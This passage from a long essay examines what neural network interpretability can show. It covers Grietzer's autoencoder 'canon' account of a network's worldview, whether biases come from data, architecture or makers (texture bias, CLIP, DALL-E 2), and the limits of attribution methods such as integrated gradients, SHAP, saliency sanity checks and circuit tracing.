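Remixing two features can also change what each one stands for. An autoencoder that redraws rectangles might have one feature for length and another for width, so that a 5 by 3 rectangle has the code (5, 3). A second autoencoder might use the sum and difference instead, giving the code (8, 2), and its decoder would recover the length as (8 + 2)/2 and the width as (8 − 2)/2. The two networks redraw every rectangle identically, so nobody could tell from the inputs and copies alone whether a network's features stood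 for length and width or for overall size and elongation.

After every remix, the same inputs still share a copy, and the canon keeps its internal distances. The Liberated Mathematician explains these distances with a sphere, where the distance between two points can be measured straight through the middle or along the surface. The coats (1, 1) and (2, 2) are as far apart along the line as (2, 2) and (3, 3), whatever codes the encoder gives them. An interpretation of the network as having a certain outlook can therefore be correct about the canon and the projection even if every claim about a single feature is arbitrary.

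This is a problem for the part of Grietzer's argument that relies on distances between codes, which he says logically fix the feature function. At best they fix it up to rotations, reflections and shifts. For example, the codes t and 5 − t give the same distances between coats. The canon alone doesn't even determine those distances, since cubing the codes changes the distances but not the canon. In a real network, training or later layers may favour one mixture of features over the others, but the canon doesn't contain that information.

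Yet remixing is a much smaller problem for a worldview than for a catalogue of features. Olah's plan to read the weights as a program needs the right parts, but a description of what the network preserves, merges and leaves out doesn't depend on how anyone divides the code into features.

The canon also doesn't determine how a network treats objects outside it. A network whose encoder copies the left sleeve, f(x, y) = x, has the same canon as the averaging network, the line y = x, but it reconstructs (3, 1) as (3, 3) instead of (2, 2). The two networks' outputs differ for every lopsided coat. The Liberated Mathematician notes that a trained autoencoder projects inputs near the canon to the nearest point on it. This would favour averaging, since (2, 2) is 1.41 from (3, 1) and (3, 3) is 2 away. But it requires some lopsided coats in the training set, because both networks reconstruct matched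 coats without error. A sample of the canon contains only matched coats, so a second network trained on such a sample could acquire the same canon and still treat lopsided coats differently, unless something in its design favoured averaging.

Defining the canon as the inputs that come back unchanged also makes it sensitive to small errors in the decoder. Suppose the decoder makes its copies 10 per cent too small, so that g(t) = (0.9t, 0.9t). The coat (2, 2) comes back as (1.8, 1.8), and only (0, 0) comes back unchanged. The canon has shrunk from a line to a point, although the network represents coats much as it did before. A safer definition is every copy the decoder can make, which is still the whole line. The two definitions coincide only when copying a copy changes nothing, but The Liberated Mathematician treats them as equivalent.

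### Distinctions without beliefs

Even if a network has a well-defined canon of features, "worldview" usually means more than a way of sorting things. A worldview also includes beliefs about what is true and values about what matters, which a set of distinctions doesn't contain. For example, a devout person and an atheist might agree completely about which texts are prayers, which are blasphemous and which are closest in tone, but disagree about whether anyone hears the prayers.

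*The Generative Unconscious (Introduction)*, an essay on large AI models, similarly argues that language models turn a medical paper and a conspiracy theory into neighbouring regions of one statistical space, even though their claims are incompatible. In the essay's words, the models "encompass everything precisely by believing nothing".

Stunlaw's *Vector Theory* (2026) proposes instead that direction in vector space works as a graded kind of truth, so that a system treats two ideas as compatible to the extent that their vectors point the same way, whether or not the ideas correspond to anything in the world. This is a fair description of how software uses similarity scores, but similarity is a poor measure of compatibility. "The shop is open" and "the shop is closed" share a subject and occur in similar contexts, so a network is likely to store them close together, even though they can't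 both be true of the same shop at the same time.

A better reply is based on the canon. The coat network contains no statement that sleeves match, but it handles every input as if they did. This works like a presupposition, which is closer to a belief than a distinction is. But it is a weak sort of belief, because the canon also contains (1000, 1000) and (−5, −5), which describe no real coat. The canon limits how coats can vary but contains no information about which coats exist or how common they are. A model that also learned probabilities would come closer to having beliefs.

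As for values, nothing in the canon ranks one coat above another. The projection does depend on which errors matter most. If training penalises errors in the left sleeve three times as heavily as errors in the right, the best copy of (3, 1) is the one that minimises

3(t − 3)² + (t − 1)²,

which gives t = 2.5. The network redraws the coat as (2.5, 2.5) instead of (2, 2), closer to its left sleeve. One could call this a rudimentary kind of caring about left sleeves, but an engineer chose the penalty.

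Grietzer could answer that by "worldview" he never meant a set of beliefs. He compares what an autoencoder provides with *Stimmung*, Martin Heidegger's term for mood, and describes a mood as a presumed view of the whole that comes before any attitude to a particular thing. A gloomy person may not have concluded anything, but will reach some conclusions more easily than others. This idea is coherent and avoids most of the objection. But learning a network's "worldview" in this sense wouldn't tell us what the network would assert or try to bring about.

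### Networks that have no canon

A canon requires outputs of the same kind as the inputs. InceptionV1 takes in a photograph and returns scores for categories, so there is no copy to compare with the original. A language model takes in text and returns probabilities for the next word. Both have feature spaces, but neither has a projection or a canon in Grietzer's sense.

Someone could train a separate decoder to turn a classifier's activations back into pictures, but the resulting canon would depend on that decoder. Suppose a layer holds only a coat's average sleeve length, t. A decoder trained on coats with equal sleeves would turn t into left and right lengths of (t, t). If every coat in the training set had a left sleeve one unit longer than the right, the decoder would instead turn t into (t + 0.5, t − 0.5). The canon would then be the line y = x − 1, even though the original layer had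 not changed.

A sparse autoencoder trained on a network's activations has an encoder and a decoder, so it has a canon, but the canon's members are activation vectors rather than photographs or texts. Taken literally, the canon may also be almost empty, because the penalty on large codes shrinks them. Suppose an activation vector of length 1 points exactly along a dictionary entry and the penalty weight λ is 0.2. The best code z minimises (1 − z)² + 0.2z, which gives z = 0.9, so the reconstruction is 0.1 too short. The same is true of any longer vector along that entry. In this simple case, the autoencoder reproduces only the zero vector exactly. The canon could be larger if one again counts everything the decoder can produce, or if sparsity is enforced in some other way.

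Generative models present the opposite difficulty. Grietzer acknowledged in 2017 that the standard autoencoder was already old-fashioned and mentioned generative adversarial networks as a newer variant. A basic one turns random codes into images but has no encoder, so we can collect the images it makes, but it has no rule for redrawing a picture we give it. A language model also produces text, but it gives nearly every possible text some small probability, so a researcher would have to decide how probable a text must be to belong to the canon.

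Other systems use a different notion of similarity. *Is a vibe the same thing as a style?*, a post on the blog It's Her Factory, objects to Grietzer's treating them as the same. A style depends on content, such as the guitars and drums of a rock song, whereas recommendation algorithms compare how vectors are aligned, so a "chill" playlist can contain both Madonna and The Neville Brothers. The post also mentions "liminal space", a vibe shared by office hallways, loading docks and hotel atriums at night, which contain different objects but are all empty and strange.

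The objection is reasonable for systems that compare only directions. They would treat the coats (1, 1) and (3, 3) as identical, because both vectors point the same way. But Grietzer's autoencoder has to reproduce the coats' actual sizes, so it gives them different codes. Two systems can therefore use the same vectors but differ in which ones they treat as similar, so attributing a worldview to a feature space also requires specifying how the vectors are compared.

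### Worldview or compression

The definitions also apply to things that nobody would say have a worldview. For example, a rule that rounds every number to the nearest whole number has an encoder, a decoder and a projection, which turns 2.7 into 3. Its canon is the whole numbers. If meeting the definitions were enough, "worldview" would just mean compression that loses some information.

Grietzer also requires that the objects in a canon be comparable with one another in the same respects, which makes them possible states of a single system rather than a mere collection. This is a useful account of what a good compression does, but whole numbers are comparable in this way too, so the formal conditions don't distinguish a rule for rounding numbers from Kafka's work. They differ in degree, by how many different things each covers and how much someone who has grasped it can infer about new cases.

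That suggests a test for the network in the earlier example, which associates wolves with snow. If it only confuses huskies with wolves, it needs no broader description. But if it also identifies boats by water and cows by grass, someone who knew that it classifies things by their surroundings could predict its mistakes on objects they had never seen it classify. A general outlook would then be a useful summary of its behavior, and failed predictions would count against the claim. "A Theory of Vibe" argues from mathematics and literary examples, not from experiments of this kind.

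A successful prediction might still be better evidence of the collection's coherence than of the network's. In a long response to Grietzer, pseudopodium's *Manifolds* (2020) points out that a surface fitted to examples of a category shows only what people mean by the category's name, and that people must first agree on that meaning. Some categories also depend on information missing from the data. For example, sound alone can't determine whether music is nostalgic. For an American sports fan, the national anthem probably isn't nostalgic, but their old high school's fight song might be. An autoencoder trained on recordings that one person found nostalgic would still have a canon, but that canon might be unified only for that listener.

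### Shown but not paraphrased

Grietzer expects that when a network passes the test and has a general outlook, usually nobody will be able to say what that outlook is. One could print all the weights, but no reader could use them, and he thinks people can share such an outlook only by assembling a set of objects that express it. People do sometimes find words later, and Grietzer gives the examples "Kafkaesque", "Pinteresque" and "Borgesian", which name patterns that people first learned from literature. But "Kafkaesque" refers to examples of the pattern more than it describes the pattern, so a person who knows none of the examples will learn little from the word.

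If interpretation requires a statement in human terms, an outlook that can be shown but not stated remains uninterpreted. That requirement seems too strict when a person has learned the outlook. Grietzer offers a reasonable standard. A person grasps a style when they can judge whether a set of objects has it and how two objects that fit it differ within its framework. Researchers could test both abilities by showing people part of a network's canon, then asking them to sort new objects and say which of two is closer to a third. A person whose answers matched the network's would have a good claim to understanding its distinctions.

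Such understanding is hard to check, though, because any finite set of examples fits many rules. The coats (1, 1), (2, 2) and (5, 5) all satisfy y = x, but they also satisfy

y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 5),

which would admit (3, −1) to the canon. Nobody would naturally choose the second rule for coats. With faces or paragraphs it is much less clear which rule is natural, and two people could agree on every example so far and disagree on the next one. If they could state their rules, they could find the difference by comparing them. Without a statement, they have to wait for a case that divides them.

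A canon is also incomplete, because most real objects don't quite fit it, and matched coats don't show what the network does with a lopsided one. To learn that, a learner needs to see misfits beside their copies. The single pair (3, 1) and (2, 2) rules out a network that copies the left sleeve, since that network would turn (3, 1) into (3, 3). Matched coats can't rule it out, because copying the left sleeve leaves them unchanged.

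## Whether the view belongs to the data, the architecture or the makers

If a network has an outlook like the one Grietzer describes, it could come from the training pictures, the network's design, or the people who built it. Critics of machine vision have focused on the pictures, and the usual remedy is to add more varied ones. The media scholar Fabian Offert and the art historian Peter Bell think this leaves out part of the problem. Besides dataset bias, they describe perceptual bias, the difference between how people expect a vision system to represent the world and how its design makes it represent the world.

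Convolutional networks rely on fine texture more than people expect. They also represent each object across many polysemantic neurons, and training on more varied photographs wouldn't obviously change that.

The distinction is useful, although the definition depends partly on the observer. The gap would also close if people learned what to expect, even if the network stayed the same.

Offert and Bell apply the idea to feature visualisations, which look like noise unless researchers add constraints that make them legible to people. They call the results technical metapictures, which they regard as images about machine seeing rather than views of what the machine sees. The image theorist W. J. T. Mitchell used "metapicture" for a picture about picturing, such as Velázquez's *Las Meninas*, which shows the painter at a canvas whose front we can't see.

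### Fences, sunglasses and cliffs

Offert and Bell still think that such images can expose faults in a dataset. They studied a version of InceptionV3, a successor to InceptionV1, trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from the internet. The visualisation for "fence" contained human figures as well as mesh, and Offert and Bell found a few pictures of people confined behind fences among the 1,300 training photographs for that class. The visualisation for "sunglasses" contained landscapes, and many of the training photographs were close-ups with scenery reflected in the lenses. Offert and Bell had at first seen the scenery as desert, a detail they had added themselves.

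They then ran one of the fence photographs through Google's reverse image search. The person in it was more prominent than the fence, but the search led to Wikipedia's article on chain-link fencing. They inferred that Google's system probably had some connection with ImageNet, though they admit nobody outside Google can verify this.

The evidence for that last step is weak. It rests on one photograph, which did contain a fence, and a system trained on other pictures might have given the same answer. The findings about the dataset are better supported, because Offert and Bell could check them against the photographs. But they picked the visualisations for being odd, so we don't know how many classes showed nothing unusual.

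A third case suggests that the view may belong to the makers. UC Santa Barbara's *Peering Inside the Black Box* describes a network that separates explicit images from harmless ones. When the computer scientist Gabriel Goh generated the images that it rated least explicit, most looked like cliffs or dams. Goh guessed that the programmers had used photographs of cliffs as examples of harmless pictures. Offert takes this to show that visualisation also reveals the perspective of the people who built the machine. If Goh is right, though, their perspective entered through the data, and retraining without the cliffs should remove it. Makers mostly influence a network by choosing its data and design, so their contribution is hard to isolate.

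### DALL-E 2 and the words on the signs

OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 is an exception, because its makers intervened after training. *A sign that spells* (Offert and Phan, 2024) cites a test in which 97 per cent of the people it drew for prompts such as "CEO" or "director" looked white and male. In July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique to make its pictures reflect the diversity of the world's population, but didn't say how it worked. The same day, a Twitter user named Andy Baio posted the results of a deliberately unfinished prompt, "a sign that spells". DALL-E 2 had drawn people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding these words to the end of some prompts, where they became the text of the sign.

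OpenAI openly had ChatGPT rewrite users' requests before passing them to DALL-E 3. In early 2024, a similar technique led Google's Gemini models to draw racially diverse Nazis.

If Baio was right, OpenAI changed only the prompts and left DALL-E 2's weights the same. Anyone who judged the model's feature space by its pictures would then have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had altered the feature space.

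Offert and Phan argue that the model reproduced the dominance of whiteness in Western visual culture all too accurately, whereas critics usually treat this kind of bias as a gap that more diverse training pictures would fill. In their account, a model breaks down human concepts such as race into positions in a feature space and rebuilds them as "machinic concepts". They say whiteness survived this process so well that OpenAI could counter it only from outside the model. They want critics to study models as well as datasets, which have in any case grown too large to inspect without a model's help.

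That practical advice is sound, but the case doesn't show that the model added any bias of its own. The model reproduced its data accurately, as one would expect if all the bias came from the data. It would be evidence of a contribution from the model if, for example, white men made up 60 per cent of the chief executives in the training set but 97 per cent of those in the output.

### The logic of embedding

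Leonardo Impett and Offert make a stronger claim for the design. They study embedding, which represents pictures, words or sounds as vectors whose distances stand for similarity. In *There Is a Digital Art History* (2023), they tested CLIP, OpenAI's caption-matching network, on 10,000 Google Street View images from all over Paris, measuring how closely it associated each one with the words "A photo of Paris". The scores were highest in the centre, especially at landmarks, and much lower towards the outskirts. The areas that scored highest for "Los Angeles" were on the periphery. They conclude that anyone who studies pictures with CLIP is also studying CLIP.

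The map of Paris could simply reflect which parts of the city people photograph and caption. In *Vector Media*, a talk based on their book of the same name, Impett and Offert (2025) later argued that bias is also a matter of "the logic of representation itself". Embedding makes text, images and sound measurable against one another, and they call the value a cultural object gains in this way neural exchange value. They also argue that embedding's built-in assumptions about the nature of knowledge shape and even determine those of AI in general.

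The embedding format does impose something, whatever the training data. It gives any two items a degree of similarity, even a photograph of a tomato and a sentence about inheritance tax, and the score can't show that the comparison makes no sense. But the format doesn't determine which items end up close together.

*Ethology of Latent Spaces* (Boisnard, 2026) shows how widely models can differ in scoring the same artworks as political. It tested 301 artworks on three models, each of which embeds pictures and text in a shared space. Each artwork's score was its position along the direction obtained by subtracting the vector for "apolitical neutral" from the one for "political engaged". The share of works on the political side was 59.4 per cent for Google's SigLIP, 33.3 per cent for OpenAI's CLIP, and 4 per cent for OpenCLIP, which was trained on a public collection of web images.

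These percentages depend on where zero falls. The scores are tiny (the highest in SigLIP is 0.052), so adding a small constant to all of them could move many works across zero without changing their order. The order is better evidence, and it also differs between the models. African masks had the two highest scores in SigLIP but were on the apolitical side in OpenAI's CLIP.

The models differ in training data, and SigLIP also differs in its training objective. OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP share the same basic design, so data is the most likely reason for the gap between them, though their training may have differed in other ways. Boisnard's explanations go further than this evidence supports, and they are flexible enough to fit almost any result. For example, Boisnard suggests that SigLIP rates few works as colonial because its training data may lack postcolonial criticism, but also concludes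 that SigLIP projects a contemporary critical vocabulary onto art.

The research project AI Forensics uses the example of a convolutional network trained only on fractals to separate design from data. The network has never processed a photograph, yet it works as a vision system, and the project argues that it obviously has a "way of seeing". But fractals are pictures too, and somebody chose them. An untrained network with random weights would better test what the design contributes.

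### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested one difference between people and networks directly. They used software that repaints one picture in the style of another to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these images from 160 objects and 48 textures, all of which the four networks they tested could recognise separately. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and chose one of 16 categories. If n_s answers match the shape and n_t match the texture, the shape score is

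n_s / (n_s + n_t),

and answers that match neither don't count. People scored 95.9 per cent. The networks scored 42.9 (AlexNet), 31.2 (GoogLeNet), 22.1 (ResNet-50) and 17.2 (VGG-16). GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the network in which Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and dog-head circuits. The two findings are compatible, because a network can detect shapes and still go by texture when the two conflict.

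To find the cause of the texture bias, Geirhos and colleagues kept the ResNet-50 architecture and changed the training images. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. Training on these images raised the network's shape score from 22 to 81 per cent. The researchers concluded that the bias was "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data".

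A further test suggests why ImageNet has this effect. A modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right answer among its top five guesses for 70 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures. When it was trained and tested on the repainted pictures, the figure was only 10 per cent. Local detail is nearly enough for ImageNet, so training on it does little to make a network learn shapes. This weakens Offert and Bell's first example of perceptual bias, which they describe as appearing "naturally" in all common convolutional networks.

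### Trouble with the score, and newer networks

Later researchers found problems with the test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the borrowed textures also carried colour and bits of shape, and covered the background as well as the object. The human participants answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures did. Geirhos and colleagues used the same test images before and after retraining, so retraining did change the network, but it may have made the network less sensitive to background texture rather than better at shapes.

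The ratio also does not measure how well a network recognises either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network with 8 per cent accuracy on shapes and 2 per cent on textures gets the same score as one with 80 and 20 per cent.

Burgert and colleagues damaged one kind of information at a time, rather than putting cues in conflict, and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. Shuffling the squares of a 6-by-6 grid disrupts local shape, a smoothing filter reduces texture, and greyscale removes colour.

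| | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (newer convolutional network) | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (vision transformer trained with captions) | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Comparing rows is safer than comparing columns, since shuffling may do more damage than smoothing. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design but very different results, and CLIP comes close to people in every column.

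Kim and colleagues tested networks with separate pictures of shapes and textures, and found that ResNet-50 had almost no bias toward either. Its texture score was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the older test. Two families of large models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, were biased toward shape. However, this test measures which cues a network can use, not which cue determines its answer when the two conflict.

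### The same pictures in a different order

In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) kept the network's design and the subjects of the photographs the same but changed the image quality during training. They imitated the development of human vision from birth to age 25 by starting with blurred, low-contrast, weakly coloured pictures, like those a baby sees, and gradually improving them. On the older test, the shape score of ResNet-50 rose from 0.34 to as much as 0.90. A milder version reached 0.70 with slightly better accuracy than ordinary training. When the same degradations came in random order, the network relied less on shape than it did with the natural order. A preference can therefore depend on the course of training as well as on what the pictures show.

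A sceptic can accept these measurements and still deny that a network has a view, since a shape score records only one tendency. As with the wolves and snow, saying that a network "goes by shape" is useful only if it predicts behaviour on other tests. Lu and colleagues ran such a test, using abstract shapes hidden in the layout of natural scenes. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures, which scores well on the older test, recognised only 14 per cent of the hidden shapes. The ordinary version recognised 9 per cent, so the preference for shape barely carried over. The network with the developmental training recognised 36 per cent, more than two commercial models of the time, GPT-4o (15 per cent) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (21 per cent). "Goes by shape" describes that network somewhat better, though it still missed most of the shapes.

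Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on different kinds of images and found that it relied most on local shape with everyday photographs, more on colour with medical images, and more on texture with satellite images. This is evidence against attributing such preferences to the architecture alone. It doesn't show that a particular trained network has no outlook of its own, since people's outlooks also depend on their upbringing.

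### Separating the three sources

A proper comparison would train every combination of several designs and several datasets, with the same objective and training schedule, and repeat each combination from different random starting weights. Changing one thing at a time isn't enough, because the effects may not simply add up. Suppose two designs had these shape scores:

| | Ordinary photographs | Repainted photographs |
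|---|---|---|
| Design A | 20 | 80 |
| Design B | 40 | 60 |

Repainting adds 60 points for design A but only 20 for design B. The designs differ by 20 points on each dataset, but in opposite directions, so both average 50. In a case like this, nobody could say how much of the preference comes from the data and how much from the design.

To test the makers' influence, a researcher would need a separate comparison that keeps the architecture and the available pictures fixed and varies only the makers' decisions, such as the labels, the choice of harmless examples or the order of training. For a system like DALL-E 2, the researcher would run the same weights with and without the words added to users' prompts. Even a clear effect would show only that a decision mattered. To attribute the effect to the makers' outlook, the researcher would also need a record of why they made that decision, since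 they may have chosen cliffs as harmless examples only because they had photographs of cliffs to hand.

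## What attribution methods can and cannot show

Attribution methods score each part of an input for its contribution to a single output. On a photograph, the scores form a map, often called a saliency map, which is brightest where the pixels contributed most. These methods address questions about individual cases, such as why a network classified a particular husky as a wolf and whether the snow in the picture contributed. A shape score can't answer such questions because it summarises the network's outputs for hundreds of pictures.

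### Three ways to score an input

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one pixel gets slightly brighter and the others stay the same. A gradient map shows this rate for each pixel, using the same calculation that training applies to weights. If a network computes 3x₁ − 2x₂, the gradients are 3 and −2 whatever the values of x₁ and x₂.

Gradients become misleading where the output levels off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

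f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. Their alternative, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline, such as a black image, that stands for the absence of information. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

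IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is their product, 1. With a baseline of 1, the path runs from 1 to 2, where the function is flat, so the score is 0.

| Method, at x = 2 | Score | What the score measures |
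|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | The effect of a very small change in x |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 1 | The difference between f(2) and f(0) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 1 | 0 | The difference between f(2) and f(1) |

All three numbers are correct, but neither zero means that x doesn't matter, since lowering x from 2 to 0.5 halves the output.

Integrated gradients always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. With several inputs there are many ways to divide that total. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide it by treating the inputs as players who join a team. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used method SHAP on them:

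1. Start with every input absent.
2. Add the inputs one at a time, noting how much each one changes the output.
3. Do this for every possible order and average each input's changes.

As a formula, with n inputs,

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where S runs over all sets of inputs that leave out i, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

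Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients follow the straight path from the baseline to the input, where x₁ is always the smaller number, so x₁ gets a score of 1 and x₂ gets 0. Shapley values average over both orders of changing the inputs from their baseline values. In either order, the first change leaves the output at 0 and the second raises it to 1, so each input gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

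Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values satisfy three reasonable conditions, one of which is that the scores add up to the output. But the proof assumes a definition of what it means for an input to be absent. Most networks can't process a picture with missing pixels, so Lundberg and Lee average the output over values that the missing inputs might have had. Programs often choose these values independently of the rest of the picture, which can produce pictures unlike any in the training data.

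An input can also get a high score without being related to what the network predicts. Suppose a sensor reading x₁ is a signal plus noise, and a second sensor reading x₂ is the noise alone. A network that computes x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal perfectly. All these methods can give x₂ a substantial score, although x₂ is unrelated to the signal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* counts this as a failure of the methods. It is a failure if the user wants to learn about the world, but the scores correctly show that the network uses x₂.

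### Testing maps on scrambled networks

A saliency map can look convincing because it outlines the object a person would have pointed to. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights of InceptionV3 and several smaller networks with random ones, starting at the output and working back one layer at a time, and redrew the maps after each step. In a separate test, they randomised only one layer.

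Randomizing the network's weights changed plain gradient maps and the maps from GradCAM, a method that makes coarse maps from the last convolutional layer. The maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each rectifier during the backward pass, barely changed even when every weight was random. The maps from Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM and guided backpropagation, also barely changed.

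With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the pattern of positive and negative scores stopped resembling the original almost at once. The outline remained because the method multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the picture and the baseline. With a black baseline, any black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are, so a white digit on a black background will show up in the map of any network.

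Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. These networks did no better than chance on new pictures, yet their guided backpropagation maps still highlighted most of the digit. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar pictures. In a simple one-layer convolutional network, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. This pattern is constant across a uniform area but changes at an edge, so edges stand out even when the weights are random.

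Maps that failed these tests can't be used, on pictures like these, as evidence of what a network learned. The failures may not mean that the methods are unreliable in general. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the randomisation on pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed, and its maps highlighted the relevant object. When a picture contains only one object, a good map and a useless one may both outline it. Passing is still only weak evidence that a map shows what the network learned, since a map of meaningless numbers calculated from the weights would also change when the weights did.

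Maps can also differ between networks that perform equally well. *Signal or noise* compared networks that classify heart recordings and differed only in their random seeds. All were accurate, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The networks may have relied on different parts of the heartbeat, in which case the maps correctly reflected this difference. Either way, a doctor couldn't draw conclusions about hearts from one network's map alone.

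### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some scores can't reliably answer the questions people use them for. They consider a user who wants to know how the output behaves when one input moves within a certain range of its current value. For example, a rejected loan applicant may ask whether a higher credit score would help. The user sees only the attribution scores and has to choose between two possibilities, such as "rising" and "falling". The theorem makes three assumptions:

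- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.
- The input can vary around its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range that the user asks about.
- The possible networks are varied enough to include ones that behave in any chosen way inside the range and consist of straight pieces outside it. Networks with rectifiers meet this condition at quite modest sizes.

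Two small networks with a single input illustrate the idea of the proof. The input is x = 2, the baseline is 0, and the user asks whether the output rises or falls between 1.5 and 2.5. Straight lines join the points in the table.

| x | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of network A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Output of network B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In this range A rises and B falls. Completeness requires the score to equal f(2) − f(0), which is 1 for both, so any rule based only on the score must answer "falling" with the same probability p for each. The rule is right about B with probability p and about A with probability 1 − p, so its average accuracy across the two is 1/2, the same as a coin toss.

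The full proof shows that for any behaviour inside the range and any score, some network has both, because one can bend the function between the range and the baseline until it gives that score. With many inputs, one can choose a function that depends on only one of them, and linearity reduces the problem to the case in the table.

The rule is therefore "no better than random guessing" because its chance of being right about the least favourable rising network plus its chance of being right about the least favourable falling one can't exceed 1, and a rule that ignores the scores can also reach 1. This limits what the rule can guarantee, but it doesn't imply that the scores mislead half the time on the networks people train.

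Bilodeau and colleagues tested how much of the problem remains in ordinary cases by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. They found the true answers by moving an input up and down by a tenth of its range and recording the output. SHAP and integrated gradients had accuracy close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients and other local methods did much better on some tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to chance. The image tests scored individual pixels, but people usually read attribution maps by region, so the maps may be more useful than these results suggest.

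### Questions that remain answerable

Several questions can still be answered despite the theorem. If the network is linear, all the usual methods describe it correctly. The gradient reliably predicts the effect of a small enough change to the input, and in the table it is +1 for A and −1 for B. For larger changes, a user with access to the network can run it on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely, then choosing a method that answers it. They criticise researchers who used Shapley values to study cancer trials and took scores near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. To learn whether a rule has an effect, researchers should remove it and recalculate.

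They also calculate how many random trials such testing needs when the output can't change faster than the input. Suppose the user wants to detect any change of at least 0.01 in the output when one input moves by up to 0.05. The probability of success with n trials is at least 1 − 0.6ⁿ, so five trials are enough for 92 per cent. Testing ten pixels that may matter jointly, such as those of a watermark on an X-ray, takes about 20,000 trials. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so nobody could test all the pixels of a photograph this way.

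Altering the input can also mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a picture with erased pixels looks unnatural, so the output may drop merely because the training data contained nothing like it. For the husky, replacing the snow with a realistic lawn is a better test than blacking it out, but someone must first suspect that the network relies on the snow.

Even perfectly accurate scores for every pixel would reveal little about a network's features. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same scores, however they compute that output. This is sensible for assigning credit to inputs, but it means the scores can't show how a network works. A network that adds x and y and then doubles the result gets the same scores as one that doubles each number before adding, although only the first represents x + y. A method has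 to score what happens inside the networks to tell them apart.

### Attribution graphs

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that traces contributions from one internal feature to the next in a language model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how it works. A transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a part made of ordinary neurons, which processes the information at each word. The method replaces the neurons with something easier to read:

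1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each of its features reads the model's running vector at one layer and helps to reproduce the neurons' output at that layer and all later ones.
2. Run the model on one prompt. Record where its attention goes and hold that fixed, along with the factors that rescale its vectors.
3. At each word and layer, add an error term equal to whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The rebuilt model now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
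4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, again as activation times weight.
5. Remove the features and connections with little influence on the answer, and group similar features by hand.

Because step 2 freezes the complicated parts, the total input to each feature is a plain sum. If one feature contributes 3, another −1 and an error term 0.5, the total is 2.5. For a sum like this, integrated gradients and Shapley values with a baseline of zero give the same scores, although they differ for min(x₁, x₂).

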